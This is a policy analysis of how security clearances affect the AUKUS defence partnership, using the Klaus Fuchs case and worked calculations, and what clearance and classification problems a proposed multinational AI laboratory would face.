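People who work on AUKUS tend to mention clearances together with other obstacles. In September, experts told the House of Commons Defence Committee (2025) that American export rules, visas and clearance procedures were barriers to the partnership. If a specialist arrives six months late, all three may have contributed, but it is hard to say how much of the delay each one caused because the waits can overlap.

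Suppose a British specialist needs a clearance that takes four months and a visa that takes three. The project also needs an export licence before the specialist can start. If all three applications begin on the same day, the specialist can start when the slowest one is finished. The table uses Braund's figures for the licence, and the clearance and visa figures are invented for the example.

| | Licence takes 6 months | Licence takes 1 month |
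|---|---|---|
| Wait with a 4-month clearance | 6 months | 4 months |
| Wait if the clearance took no time | 6 months | 3 months |
| Delay due to the clearance | None | 1 month |

If the specialist had to get each permission before applying for the next, the clearance would add four months in either case. The same four-month clearance can therefore add zero, one or four months of delay. To measure the real effect, a programme would have to record when each application began and ended, and which one the specialist was still waiting for at the end. No witness who discussed clearances gave such figures.

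The example also suggests that the export reforms may have made clearances a more important cause of delay. When licences took six months, faster vetting would not have helped this specialist. Now that licences take about a month, the clearance is the longest wait. Managers may complain more about clearances even though vetting is no slower.

A specialist waiting for clearance delays a submarine only if other work depends on that person. The evidence on Pillar 1 suggests that other problems are larger. All three contractors named the pace of government decisions as a challenge. Lovegrove thought the biggest risk was that the government would not plan its investments in Barrow well enough to release the money on time. The yard has been producing a submarine about every 36 months and has to reach one every 18 months, which requires new buildings, a stronger supply chain and thousands more workers.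 According to the committee's April report, investment in the yard had already slipped.

The committee's report attributes the partnership's problems mainly to "a lack of funding or prioritisation" rather than to technical difficulties, according to Fosse 107's *UK's landmark defence pact with US and Australia is under threat*. The three defence ministers were more optimistic, stating on 30 May 2026 that Pillar 1 "remains on track", in the Australian Naval Institute's *Joint Statement, AUKUS Defence Ministers’ Meeting*. Ministers have an interest in saying so, but even the programme's critics have not identified a submarine milestone that it missed because of clearances.

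The main cause of delay in Pillar 2 has been the lack of agreed projects. Clearances have probably made this worse by keeping small firms out of early discussions, though nobody can tell how many useful proposals the governments missed as a result.

The F-35 dispute of 2006 was about which technology the American government would release to Britain, though people can easily mistake it for a dispute about clearances. The government would have faced the same decision if it had accepted every British clearance without question. When a partner complains that "security" is holding up a programme, it helps to find out whether staff are waiting for clearances or for permission to send information abroad.

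Clearances have probably caused little delay to the AUKUS submarine programme so far. They have done more harm to particular recruits, returning experts and small companies, for whom it could be serious. The large contractors all expect friction to increase as more people move, and the timetable is a reason to take that seriously. Holt told the committee that Australia needs enough engineers to maintain visiting submarines by 2027 and its own first Virginia-class boat by 2033. Many of them will have to learn from British and American specialists on site. A specialist who arrives four months late for a training post in 2026 can usually make up the time, but a submarine that needs the same specialist for repairs has to stay in dock until they arrive.

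## Would full mutual recognition be worth the risk?

Under full mutual recognition, the countries in a joint programme would accept each other's clearances without a second investigation. This would probably add little risk for most people on the programme. A second check may be worth the delay for the few who know the secrets that would do the most damage if disclosed, but only if it uses information that the first one lacked.

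### The case for recognition

Sophia Gaston, a researcher at King's College London, told the House of Commons Defence Committee in September 2025 that problems with clearances and classifications had "profoundly inhibited" the practical use of the AUKUS export exemptions. Companies named these problems as everyday barriers, even to sharing work between their own branches in the three countries. Babcock told the committee a month later that the exemptions were already saving it some time, so she may have overstated the problem for the largest contractors.

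Advocates also argue that a second vetting largely repeats the first. If US officials investigate a British engineer, they ask about the same debts, convictions and foreign relatives as the British did, and they depend on Britain for many of the records. A scarce specialist may wait months for this second vetting to finish.

Separate clearances also encourage each country to build its own team. In Beyond the Vote's *Committee oral evidence* (2025), Harry Holt of Babcock said he did not expect the three workforces ever to become fully interchangeable, but that the countries could better manage "peaks and troughs" across their programmes if staff could move more easily. Suppose each of three shipyards needs ten reactor inspectors in its busiest months and four at other times. Separate teams would require 30 inspectors in total, while a shared team would need only 18 if the busy periods never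 overlapped.

The three governments already trust one another with very sensitive material. In the International Relations and Defence Committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2025), Gaston called them the three "most highly integrated intelligence-sharing partners". A government could still have reason to accept an ally's secret intelligence but not its judgement of an engineer. Governments that share intelligence can choose what to send each time, and a standing rule on clearances would give up some of that choice.

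### The case for national control

The country that owns a secret suffers most if it leaks. If an Australian clearance gives someone access to an American submarine's acoustic signature, Australia decides how carefully to vet that person, but a mistake endangers American crews. Australia therefore has less reason than the United States to pay for more thorough vetting. This argument is weaker for SSN-AUKUS, because Britain and Australia will operate submarines of the same design and a leak could endanger both fleets.

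Standards also differ. Sir Stephen Lovegrove told the House of Commons Defence Committee that Australia had fewer very large defence companies than its partners and less experience of this kind of work. He said Australia was improving its security and would have to do so quickly. He was describing the whole security environment rather than the quality of Australian vetting, but a government that doubts a partner's security in general will be reluctant to give up its own checks.

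Recognition could also make it easier for a country to lose its experts. Britain will send highly skilled people to train Australians, and Gaston asked how Britain could make sure they came back. But clearance rules are a crude way to keep staff at home, and better pay and careers would do less harm to the programme.

A common standard could answer some of these objections, but the three countries would have to agree on one. *AUKUS enablers?*, Greenwalt and Corben's 2024 study of the export reforms, found that Australia and Britain had copied American controls instead of developing a common standard with the United States. Australian officials had argued that their controls were already comparable, but Washington made the exemptions conditional on further changes. Mutual recognition of clearances could similarly become a requirement to adopt American vetting practices.

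The United States may not offer even that. Gaston said it had always been the most conservative of the three on security. Progress on recognition had been hard under President Biden, and she was not sure the political conditions for it would exist in the next few years.

### What a second vetting adds

A calculation with invented figures shows when a second vetting is useful. Suppose the probability that a clearance goes to someone who will betray secrets is p = 0.1%. If these errors are independent, the chance of at least one among n cleared people is 1 − (1 − p)^n.

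Suppose a second country also vets everyone and catches a share c of the errors. The probability of error for each person falls from p to p(1 − c). If the second country repeats the same checks on the same records, c will be small, perhaps 5%. If it has new information, c might be 50%.

| Second vetting | Share of errors caught | Chance of at least one error, 100 people | Chance of at least one error, 1,000 people |
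|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 9.5% | 63.2% |
| Repeats the same checks | 5% | 9.1% | 61.3% |
| Adds new checks | 50% | 4.9% | 39.4% |

Repeating the checks makes almost no difference, which supports the advocates of full mutual recognition. Their opponents also have support, because new checks nearly halve the risk for a team of 100.

Suppose that one applicant in 500 is a future traitor and that each vetting misses half of them. One vetting then wrongly clears one applicant in 1,000. A second, fully independent vetting misses half of those, which leaves one in 2,000. Squaring p, which gives one in a million, would therefore understate the risk that remains after two vettings.

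The second country has to vet an average of 1/(p × c) people to catch one traitor, which is 20,000 people if it repeats the same checks and 2,000 if it adds new ones. If each person loses 60 working days, catching one traitor with new checks takes 120,000 working days, or about 545 years of work at 220 days a year. The second country will also refuse some loyal people by mistake. If it refuses 1% of them, it loses about 20 good specialists for each traitor it catches with the new checks.

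The answer depends on what the traitor could reveal. Few governments would give up 545 years of work to protect the design of a cooling pump, but they might do so to protect information that could expose a whole submarine fleet.

Opponents of recognition are partly right when they say, as they often do, that a common clearance is only as sound as the weakest vetting behind it. The risk also depends on how many people each country sends. Suppose 0.1% of the people one country clears are traitors, compared with 0.5% in another. A team with 100 people from each country has a 45% chance of including at least one traitor, compared with 18% if all 200 came from the more careful country. But if the less careful country sends only two people to join 100 from the other, the chance rises only from 9.5% to 10.4%. The danger is greater if a hostile intelligence service deliberately recruits people from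 the country with the weakest vetting, because the errors are then no longer random.

A programme can reduce the cost by limiting the second vetting to people with wide access. About 200,000 people worked on the American, British and Canadian atomic projects during the Second World War, according to *Soviet Atomic Espionage* (1951), a study by the staff of the US Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy. Only a few hundred of them, including the German-born British physicist Klaus Fuchs, could have given the Soviet Union wide-ranging, vital information. Most of the others knew only what their own task required, and many did not know they were working on a bomb.

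### The British assurance for Klaus Fuchs

Fuchs had joined the German Communist Party before he fled to Britain in 1933. He received clearance to work on Britain's atomic project in 1941, according to the UK Government's *What's the Context?* (2020). Spartacus Educational's *Klaus Fuchs* quotes Rudolf Peierls, the physicist who recruited him, as recalling "some difficulty about security clearance" at first.

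British officials had some reason for concern about Fuchs, because by 1941 they knew that reports by the Gestapo, the Nazi secret police, had named him as a Communist. But they could not check the reports in wartime Germany, and the Gestapo was not a neutral source on a refugee from the Nazis.

In August 1943 Britain and the United States agreed to work together on the atomic bomb, and Britain prepared to send scientists to the American Manhattan Project. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, insisted that Britain clear them first. MI5, the British security service, had only one day to review Fuchs's case, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's review of Mike Rossiter's 2014 biography, *The Spy Who Changed the World*. Some MI5 officers who specialised in Communist infiltration were suspicious of him, but the project was too urgent for further enquiries.

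Britain then assured the Americans in writing that Fuchs was loyal and trustworthy. The Manhattan Project did not ask what evidence the assurance was based on because, as the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy explained, Britain was a sovereign nation. The Americans received a favourable decision without the Gestapo reports or the doubts inside MI5.

Fuchs worked in New York on separating uranium and then, from August 1944 to June 1946, at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory. He passed detailed information on both to the Soviet Union. The committee's staff estimated that Fuchs and three other men had together advanced the Soviet atomic programme by at least 18 months. They considered Fuchs by far the most damaging of the four.

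### Would American vetting have caught him?

An American investigation in 1943 or 1944 would probably have cleared Fuchs too. Investigators could not search records in Germany, where he had spent most of his life. The Soviet Union was an American ally, and the project's security staff put much of their effort into keeping out German, Italian and Japanese agents. The project was also hiring tens of thousands of people quickly. Fuchs followed security rules scrupulously and avoided talking about politics.

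The case of David Greenglass, an American machinist who spied at Los Alamos during the same period, supports this view. He had joined the Young Communist League in New York at 16 and mixed with Communists until he entered the army. American officials had far better access to his past than to Fuchs's, but they still let him work at Los Alamos.

Britain had also given assurances about the other two men in the study, Allan Nunn May and Bruno Pontecorvo. May was born in Britain and had secretly been a Communist there before the war, so British vetting could fail even when the records were in Britain. The staff had no proof that Pontecorvo had spied before he disappeared to the Soviet bloc in 1950, but assumed that Moscow had since learned everything he knew.

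The British file on Fuchs would have been more useful to the Americans than a new questionnaire. They would have learned about the Gestapo reports and could have looked for evidence of Communist links in the United States, where Fuchs had a sister whose husband had belonged to the Communist Party. They might still have decided that they needed him. Most of the project's leading American scientists believed that the work would have taken much longer without their British and Canadian colleagues.

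A second check would have had a better chance of exposing Fuchs after the war. In October 1947, British officials in Washington asked the US Atomic Energy Commission, which had taken over the project, to clear him for a visit. The commission agreed 16 days later, apparently without asking the FBI to check his name. By then, US law required the FBI to investigate Americans who needed the same kind of information, but the commission accepted British and Canadian clearances. Britain and Canada also accepted American ones, so the three countries had something close to mutual recognition in atomic research.

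By then, Fuchs's name was in a notebook among the papers from a Soviet spy case in Canada, which had become public in 1946, but nobody saw its significance for a long time, according to Time's *SPIES*. His name was also on a list of Communists and Soviet agents in a captured German document. If the FBI already had both records in 1947, as it did by 1949, a simple search might have exposed him. That would have been too late to protect the wartime secrets, since he had left Los Alamos the year before.

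Fuchs's exposure in 1950 also hurt Britain. Congress had ended most atomic cooperation with Britain in 1946, but the two governments were discussing a new partnership when Fuchs was arrested. Those talks failed, and broad cooperation did not resume until 1958. Other events contributed, including Pontecorvo's disappearance seven months after the arrest, so nobody can say how much of the delay was due to Fuchs. Still, the case shows that a government that vouches for the wrong person can lose access to its partner's secrets. That gives it a reason to vet carefully even when the secrets belong to someone else.

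### Reforms short of full recognition

Governments could save some of the lost time without accepting every foreign clearance. The table compares five reforms, including whether each would have helped against Fuchs.

| Reform | Delay it could remove | Has anyone tried it? | Would it have helped against Fuchs? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep a clearance valid during a foreign posting | Repeat vetting when the person comes home | NATO does so to a limited extent; the AUKUS countries have announced nothing | No |
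| Agree which levels match | Confusion over markings and clearances | Yes, for decades | No |
| Share vetting files | Repeated questions and record searches | Only in part between governments | Possibly, from 1943 |
| Recognise clearances for one programme | A second vetting for that programme | Yes, in NATO | No |
| Exchange adverse information promptly | Little | Yes, with mixed results | Possibly, from 1946 |

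Keeping a clearance valid abroad looks like the easiest change, and is one of the options the Defence Committee asked the British government to plan for. NATO's personnel rules offer a partial precedent, because a year with another ally's defence ministry does not by itself require a NATO body to ask for a new confirmation. The host country would have to report debts or other trouble that the home country might not notice.

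Tables of equivalent classification levels have been used the longest, including at Rolls-Royce and its American partners. Holt wanted a similar table for clearances. It would not oblige Britain to accept an Australian clearance, so it would add almost no risk, but it would save only a little time.

Recognising clearances for a single programme would save more time. NATO members already come close to this, since they accept one another's vetting for the alliance's secrets. The United States limits a foreign employee to one programme but also requires its own investigation, so the narrow permission reduces the risk without saving time.

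ADS, a British defence trade association, complained to MPs about how slowly the AUKUS countries share clearances. It recommended the F-35 and the Global Combat Air Programme as examples of how to overcome such barriers, but did not explain what either had done. The F-35 is an awkward model because its partners still depended on American decisions about what information they could see.

Full mutual recognition would also require someone to settle disputes. Greenwalt and Corben proposed a joint AUKUS body for consultation on industrial security. They also wanted the three countries to jointly approve companies for the export exemptions, with fair rules for admission and a way to challenge decisions. A similar arrangement for clearances could settle a case in which Australia clears an engineer and the United States objects. Without one, the United States might stop sending information to the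 engineer's team.

Sharing vetting files is harder, but it would do the most to make a second check useful. In March 1950, a month after Fuchs's arrest, the FBI suggested that a foreign government clearing someone for American atomic work should send a report on that person and a questionnaire that the FBI could examine. NATO's standard certificate still gives only the decision. Governments have good reasons to hold back the rest, because a file may identify informants or contain medical and financial details that the applicant gave in confidence. A short summary of any serious doubts, sent with the applicant's consent, would avoid some of these problems.

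Prompt exchange of adverse information eventually exposed Fuchs. American codebreakers found evidence of a spy in Soviet messages, the FBI linked it to a document Fuchs had written, and in September 1949 the American and British security services shared what they knew. Britain arrested him less than five months later. The Canadian notebook had been available for about four years by then, so exchanging information is not enough unless somebody searches it for the names of people who hold clearances.

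Partners could combine these reforms by matching the checks to each person's level of access. They might accept one another's SECRET clearances for a programme's own information, which would spare most staff a second investigation. For the few hundred people with the widest access, they might also exchange summaries of doubts and search their own records. The partners would still have to agree on who belonged in this smaller group, and a specialist who joined it during the project might have to wait for these checks.

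## What would a joint AI laboratory inherit?

A joint AI laboratory that published its research would need few clearances. But if its member governments classified its models or results, it would inherit nearly every rule that slows joint work on submarines and aircraft. In the worked example below, only 90 of 300 staff could start classified work within three months, and 40 could not start at all.

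Researchers have proposed several joint AI laboratories, but governments do not appear to have set one up. The proposals cover computing power, voting and money in some detail, but include much less on how staff from different countries would get permission to see one another's classified information.

### How the proposals treat security and staff

*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) argues that mid-sized economies should build advanced AI together because none of them can keep up with the United States and China alone. Under the plan, researchers would work in a few core facilities. Members would pool computing power and data, and share the trade secrets they developed jointly. Countries could take part at different levels, depending partly on the risks to national security.

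The blueprint does not discuss clearances or vetting. This omission may not matter for trade secrets, which a laboratory can protect through employment contracts. But Abecassis and colleagues also expect the partnership to strengthen its members' military capabilities, and governments would probably want to classify the military work.

*Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, describes a European institution named after the physics laboratory near Geneva. It would cost €30–35 billion over its first three years, and its members would include EU countries and trusted partners such as Britain, Switzerland and Canada. In a lower security tier, universities and companies across Europe would work on open programmes. In an upper tier, in-house teams at a secure central site would handle research with possible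 military uses.

Outside partners would get access according to their "trust level and security clearance". The plan does not appear to specify who would grant these clearances, or whether members would have to accept each other's. According to the plan, more capable AI might one day require "wide security clearances, increased vetting or more centralisation", and the institution would probably have to introduce these measures under great pressure. Pressure alone does little to shorten background checks, which is a good reason to settle the clearance rules early.

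*A Joint International AI Lab* (Cass-Beggs, da Mota and Reddy, 2025), a paper for the Canadian think tank Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), draws on the model of Biosafety Level 4 laboratories, which handle the most dangerous germs. According to a summary on the business news site PYMNTS, the paper covers ways to protect research parameters and prevent leaks, but the summary does not mention clearances. Biology laboratories are a useful model for controlling who and what leaves a building, but an AI researcher can also memorise an important idea and leave with it.

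Other proposals try to limit how much any one person or country could give away. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) describes a project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people. The project would encrypt the model's weights (the numbers it learns in training) and split them among nine founding countries, six of which would have to agree before anyone could decrypt them. Anyone who steals the weights can run a copy of the model on suitable computers.

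In *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, Miles Brundage, formerly head of policy research at OpenAI, suggests dividing research secrets between teams, much as need-to-know rules do, so that a leaker could reveal only some of them. He accepts that this would be hard on the laboratory's culture and might make the project too difficult for outsiders to trust. An older proposal, *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023), would bar scientists from joining similar AI projects after they left. Under either proposal, the laboratory would still have to decide which people to trust.

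### Open research and classified research

An open laboratory could hire anyone the host country's visa and export rules allowed. It would need no facility clearance and could use an ordinary computing cluster. It could still protect some sensitive papers at a level like NATO RESTRICTED. NATO does not require a clearance for that level, although a few countries do.

CERN for AI would start mostly with open work. Petropoulos and colleagues want it to release its early models for anyone to use. It would license more dangerous models to qualified companies and keep the most dangerous on its own computers, where customers could use them but not copy them. The laboratory could therefore move from open to secret work because its models improved, even if its subject stayed the same. Its research programmes would last five to seven years, long enough for this to happen during one.

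### When open work becomes secret

In 2026, American AI companies had an early experience of handling sensitive findings in cryptography, the mathematics that protects messages and payments. Anthropic and OpenAI were each testing unreleased models when their researchers discovered mathematical flaws in some internet encryption. In a joint statement of 5 December, published by Anthropic (2026), the companies said that they had promptly told the US government, had restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods. They described no immediate threat to the public and announced no pause in their research.

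News reports described much wider limits. *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters story published by Geo News, reported that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had paused AI cryptography research at the request of the US National Security Agency, the government's code-breaking agency. The story relied on two unnamed sources, one of whom said Anthropic had lost nearly two months to the pause. VandeHei's *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (2026) reported the same request but said it was unclear whether every company had complied.

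The agency was also considering whether to require US clearances for sensitive cryptography work in the AI industry. Such requirements are common for contractors who handle government secrets but rare in theoretical science. Reuters could not establish whether the proposal would become a formal rule or who would enforce it. One source said the government might classify the work of some non-American cryptographers and then deny them access to it.

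These cryptographers would have little chance of regaining access under existing US rules for contractors, because the Limited Access Authorization for foreigners excludes communications-security information, which might well include weaknesses in encryption. Their employers would have to seek exemptions or give the work to Americans.

A joint laboratory would face the same problem with several governments at once. Suppose a Japanese researcher at a laboratory in London used the laboratory's model to find a similar weakness. Britain might want to classify the result immediately, the United States might ask to see it first, and Japan might object if its citizen lost access. Under NATO's approach, the members would choose the classification together, with no deadline. Somebody would have to decide in the meantime whether the researcher could keep working.

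People in the industry disagree about whether such restrictions are worthwhile. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that the government was right to decide who sees what in this field. Christopher Soghoian, a cybersecurity expert, told Reuters that the effort would fail because foreign companies would do the research that Americans could not. His objection applies especially to a joint laboratory, because Japanese staff who were excluded from a finding might be able to go home and repeat the work there.

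### Whom could the laboratory clear?

Leading AI researchers come from many countries. Abecassis and colleagues examined the 100 most-cited machine-learning researchers on Google Scholar in October 2025 and found that 87 came from or worked in a country other than the United States and China.

This figure is evidence that a partnership could recruit widely, but it is a poor guide to clearances because it combines origin with workplace and leaves out citizenship. An Indian-born US citizen in California would count among the 87, and so would a Chinese citizen in Toronto. The US citizen could apply for a US clearance. The usual procedure for the Chinese citizen would be to ask the Chinese government to vouch for them, which a laboratory built partly to compete with China would be unlikely to want to do.

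The laboratory could ask each member government to vet its own citizens. Citizens of non-member countries would have no government inside the partnership to vouch for them. The host country might be able to vet those who had lived there for five years, as NATO's rules sometimes allow. Anyone it could not vet would have to stay in the open part of the laboratory.

This conflicts with the proposals' recruitment aims. EuroHPC, the EU's joint supercomputing body, chose to restrict some hiring by nationality, and Petropoulos and colleagues argue that CERN for AI must not do the same. Clearance rules would bring such restrictions back for the upper tier. Recruitment would be difficult even without them. According to European auditors, EuroHPC hired only 21 additional staff, for a total of 36, and blamed this partly on a shortage of specialists.

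### Missing agreements and a foreign-controlled site

The laboratory would also need a legal basis for sharing secrets between its members. Forethought's proposal has nine founding members, which form 36 pairs. It includes the Five Eyes countries partly because they already have arrangements for sharing sensitive information, which cover 10 of the pairs. Some of the other 26 pairs, such as Canada and Japan, also have agreements, but each missing agreement could delay the project by a year or more.

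A founding treaty with its own security rules would avoid most of these gaps, but the members would have to negotiate and ratify it. Petropoulos and colleagues prefer a Joint Undertaking, a type of EU body that can combine public and private money, because it is quicker to create. EuroHPC, a Joint Undertaking, became operational ten months after it was proposed. But an EU legal form would not turn members' national secrets into EU secrets, so classified work could still be slow to start.

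Ownership would be another problem, because if ten countries owned equal shares, each would consider the laboratory 90% foreign-owned. Countries usually deal with foreign ownership by keeping the foreign owners away from classified information, which here would shut the members out of their own laboratory. Forethought's proposal gives the United States 52% of the votes, which would solve the problem for the United States but leave the other eight founders with a laboratory under foreign control.

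The members could instead create an international body with its own security rules, as the European procurement organisation OCCAR has. They would then have to agree on who inspects the site and whose inspectors the others will believe. This would work less well if the project followed Forethought's suggestion and hired a private company to build its models. An American company would do classified work under the US rules for contractors, so staff from the other founding countries would enter its site as visitors or under narrow authorisations.

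### Classifying model weights and results

The rules for joint programmes distinguish between what members bring in and what they create together. The table applies NATO's version to an AI laboratory.

| Item | Who would classify it | Likely difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| A model that one member brings | That member | The member may want a veto over later models built on it |
| New weights that the laboratory trains | All members together | One stolen file gives away the whole model |
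| Weights trained on several members' secrets | The members that supplied the secrets, by agreement | The model might reveal any of the data |
| An unexpected discovery | The members' security authorities, after a proposal | No deadline for a decision |

Need-to-know is especially hard to apply to a model. In a paper archive, a clerk can give an engineer the German radar file and withhold the French one. If the laboratory trains one model on both files, an engineer permitted to see only the German file might also get French secrets out of the model. The laboratory could train separate models for people with different permissions, but it would lose much of the benefit of pooling data, and the training could be expensive. Abecassis and colleagues project that a leading training run will cost about $2.8 billion in 2027.

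The members would also need a rule for classifying the model's answers. When engineers use a classified file to write a report, they normally have to protect the report at a comparable level. If the members treated the weights as an ordinary SECRET file, they might have to treat everything the model wrote as SECRET, including a harmless summary of a published paper. A better rule would classify each answer by its content. A person or a program would then have to check each answer before it left the secure system, and a mistake could release a secret.

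Joint classification also affects publication. Petropoulos and colleagues hope that early open models will help small European firms. If the members owned the weights jointly under the usual rules, any one of them could block a release to outsiders. A government that feared misuse could use this veto, but doing so would also deny the model to start-ups waiting for it.

### Approving a shared computing cluster

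Security officials would have to accredit the cluster before it handled any classified data. Forethought proposes spreading data centres across the founding countries, with half the capacity in the United States. Every authority with a legitimate interest would therefore take part in the accreditation, which could mean nine authorities for one system.

A joint laboratory would need a data centre that is both large and secure, and perhaps nobody has much experience with one. Brundage describes large AI data centres as insecure and secure government ones as small. The laboratory would also change its chips and software often, and the authorities would have to update the security documents each time.

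Putting the cluster on a single site would involve fewer jurisdictions but give the host physical control. Abecassis and colleagues point to a different approach in a Franco-British project on federated learning, in which each computing centre trains on its own data and contributes to a shared model. This would help members keep their raw data at home, but the centres would still exchange information about the model, so officials would have to approve the connections between them.

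### How soon could 300 people start?

Suppose a laboratory in Britain recruits 300 staff from eight member countries (Australia, Britain, Canada, France, Germany, Japan, the Netherlands and the United States) and two non-members, Brazil and India. Every post requires a SECRET clearance. The members accept one another's clearance decisions, all the necessary agreements are in force, and the site and cluster are ready on the first day.

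The staff numbers are invented, but most of the waiting times come from official data. The Australian figure is the median for a new clearance at this level, 70 business days or 98 calendar days. The American figure, 197 days, is the average for contractors' employees. The additional 28 days to confirm each foreign clearance are based on the 20 working days' notice that Britain asked for in NATO's 2015 list of visit requests.

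| Clearance route | Staff | Wait | Able to start after 3 months | After 6 months | After 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign members' citizens, already cleared | 30 | 28 days | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| British citizens, new clearance | 60 | 25 days (2022 target) | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Australian citizens, new clearance | 20 | 126 days | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| US citizens, new clearance | 60 | 225 days | 0 | 0 | 60 |
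| Citizens of the other five members, new clearance | 90 | 225 days (assumed) | 0 | 0 | 90 |
| Brazilian and Indian citizens | 40 | No route | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 300 | | 90 | 110 | 260 |

Two-thirds of the first 90 people are British, because British citizens need no confirmation from abroad and Britain's target time for checks is short. If British checks took longer than three months, only the 30 people with existing clearances could start by then.

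The assumption about the other five members matters even more. If their citizens waited only as long as the Australians, 200 people could start within six months instead of 110. The table also uses one waiting time for everyone on a route, although some Americans would start within six months and others might wait more than a year.

Requiring TOP SECRET clearance for every post would slow the laboratory further. If the 30 cleared people already held that level, only they could start within three months, using the same method of calculation. Britain's target for most new cases is 95 days, just over three months. After six months, 101 people could have started: those 30, 51 of the 60 Britons and all 20 Australians.

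Apart from vetting, all these figures rest on optimistic assumptions. The lack of an agreement with Japan could keep the Japanese staff out for years, and a delay in accrediting the cluster would hold up all 300 people. Clearing the site could also take time, and there is no earlier multinational AI laboratory from which to estimate how long.

### How far AI moves during the wait

AI models could change a great deal while recruits wait. If developers were improving them twice as fast as a year or two before, the 225 days that an American recruit waits would bring as much progress as about 15 months did at the earlier pace. A researcher hired to improve a particular model might arrive to find it obsolete.

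The delay is also long compared with the gaps between competitors. One of Reuters' sources said that some estimates put Chinese models 90 days behind American ones. The American recruits would wait 225 days, two and a half times as long. Other staff could start earlier and the recruits could prepare on open research, so the laboratory as a whole might be delayed less. But if it needed particular experts to begin its first training run, it could lose much of the lead it hoped to gain.

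Abecassis and colleagues expect developers to use AI models to speed up AI development, so a small cleared team might do the work of a larger one. But its AI assistants would have to run on the accredited cluster, because staff could not send classified material to an ordinary commercial service. Until officials approved the cluster and the software, the team would have to do its classified work without tools that its competitors could use freely.

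### What would shorten the wait?

A small classified unit beside an open laboratory looks like the best choice if most of the work can stay open. The table shows how each option would change the example.

| Choice | Staff at work after 3 months | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Clear everyone after the treaty takes effect | 90 | The assumptions above |
| Start vetting a year before the treaty takes effect | 260 | Permission to vet people for a body that does not yet exist |
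| Let the host country clear everyone | Up to 300 | Britain clearing foreigners as fast as its target for Britons |
| Limit classified work to 60 posts | 300, including 240 on open work | Finding 60 suitable people among the first 90 |
| Agree the security instruction in advance | 90 | Has no effect on vetting times |

**Early vetting** would let the governments check recruits while they wait for the treaty to come into force. Britain's security agreement with Hungary took almost a year to come into force after signature, longer than any vetting time in the example. But British and American rules both limit vetting in advance, so the members would need an interim arrangement that allowed it. Early vetting would also occupy scarce vetting officers, making applicants for other programmes wait longer, and the work might be wasted if recruits took other jobs or the treaty failed.

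**A single host-country clearance** would give the laboratory one standard and one office handling clearances. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes a version led by the United States, with all the computing clusters on American soil and American agencies in charge of personnel security. It compares this arrangement to the F-35 programme, in which allies have limited access. The United States would first have to change its rule that only citizens can hold a clearance. Any host would also depend on foreign governments for records about most applicants, so it would probably vet them more slowly than its own citizens.

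The personal demands of security clearance could deter recruits. Vetting can involve questions about finances, drug habits and sexual preferences, and a French researcher might not want to share this with a foreign government. Cleared staff may need permission to attend conferences abroad, and in the most secure rooms they may have to work without their phones and familiar tools such as Slack. A researcher with offers from several private laboratories could easily turn the job down. The other members would also give one government the power to decide who works at their joint laboratory.

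A small classified unit would let most people start work at once. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) similarly suggests that researchers developing ways to check whether countries are keeping AI agreements could work outside the core project with lighter clearances. Their technology is less sensitive than the most powerful models, and this arrangement would make it easier to include people from other countries.

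This arrangement would divide the laboratory, which would need a separate secure cluster. The classified team could read the open team's results but could not freely share its own. Citizenship would also affect who got the most sensitive work. In the example, the laboratory would have to fill its 60 classified posts from the 60 Britons and 30 foreigners who already held clearances, so at least half of the unit would be British. The other members might reasonably ask what they were paying for. The members could reserve some posts for staff still waiting for clearance, but the unit would then start below full strength.

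The boundary between open and classified work would not stay fixed either. Anthropic and OpenAI found weaknesses in cryptography while testing what their models could do, and someone in the open part of a joint laboratory could make a similar discovery. The laboratory would then have to move the work into the classified unit, perhaps without the person who understood it best.

The members could prepare for this by **agreeing on a security instruction in advance**. Petropoulos and colleagues propose a plan in which predefined triggers, such as a dangerous new capability, would bring stricter governance into force. The members could add rules for individual discoveries, such as having a named official set a temporary classification within two days and guaranteeing that the discoverer keeps access to their own result while the governments decide.

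The laboratory could base some of its standards on existing proposals. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) proposes formal standards, including staff requirements, for the highest levels of AI security, such as SL-5. It also suggests giving AI companies unclassified information about how foreign states target their employees, which managers without clearances could use.

Negotiating such an instruction would take time, and the members would have to guess which capabilities will become dangerous. Cautious governments might classify too much, which would force more staff to wait for clearances. A government might also override the instruction under its own secrecy laws. The members could reduce that risk by writing the discoverer's right of access into the treaty, but a government that feared losing control of a major code-breaking discovery might refuse to sign.
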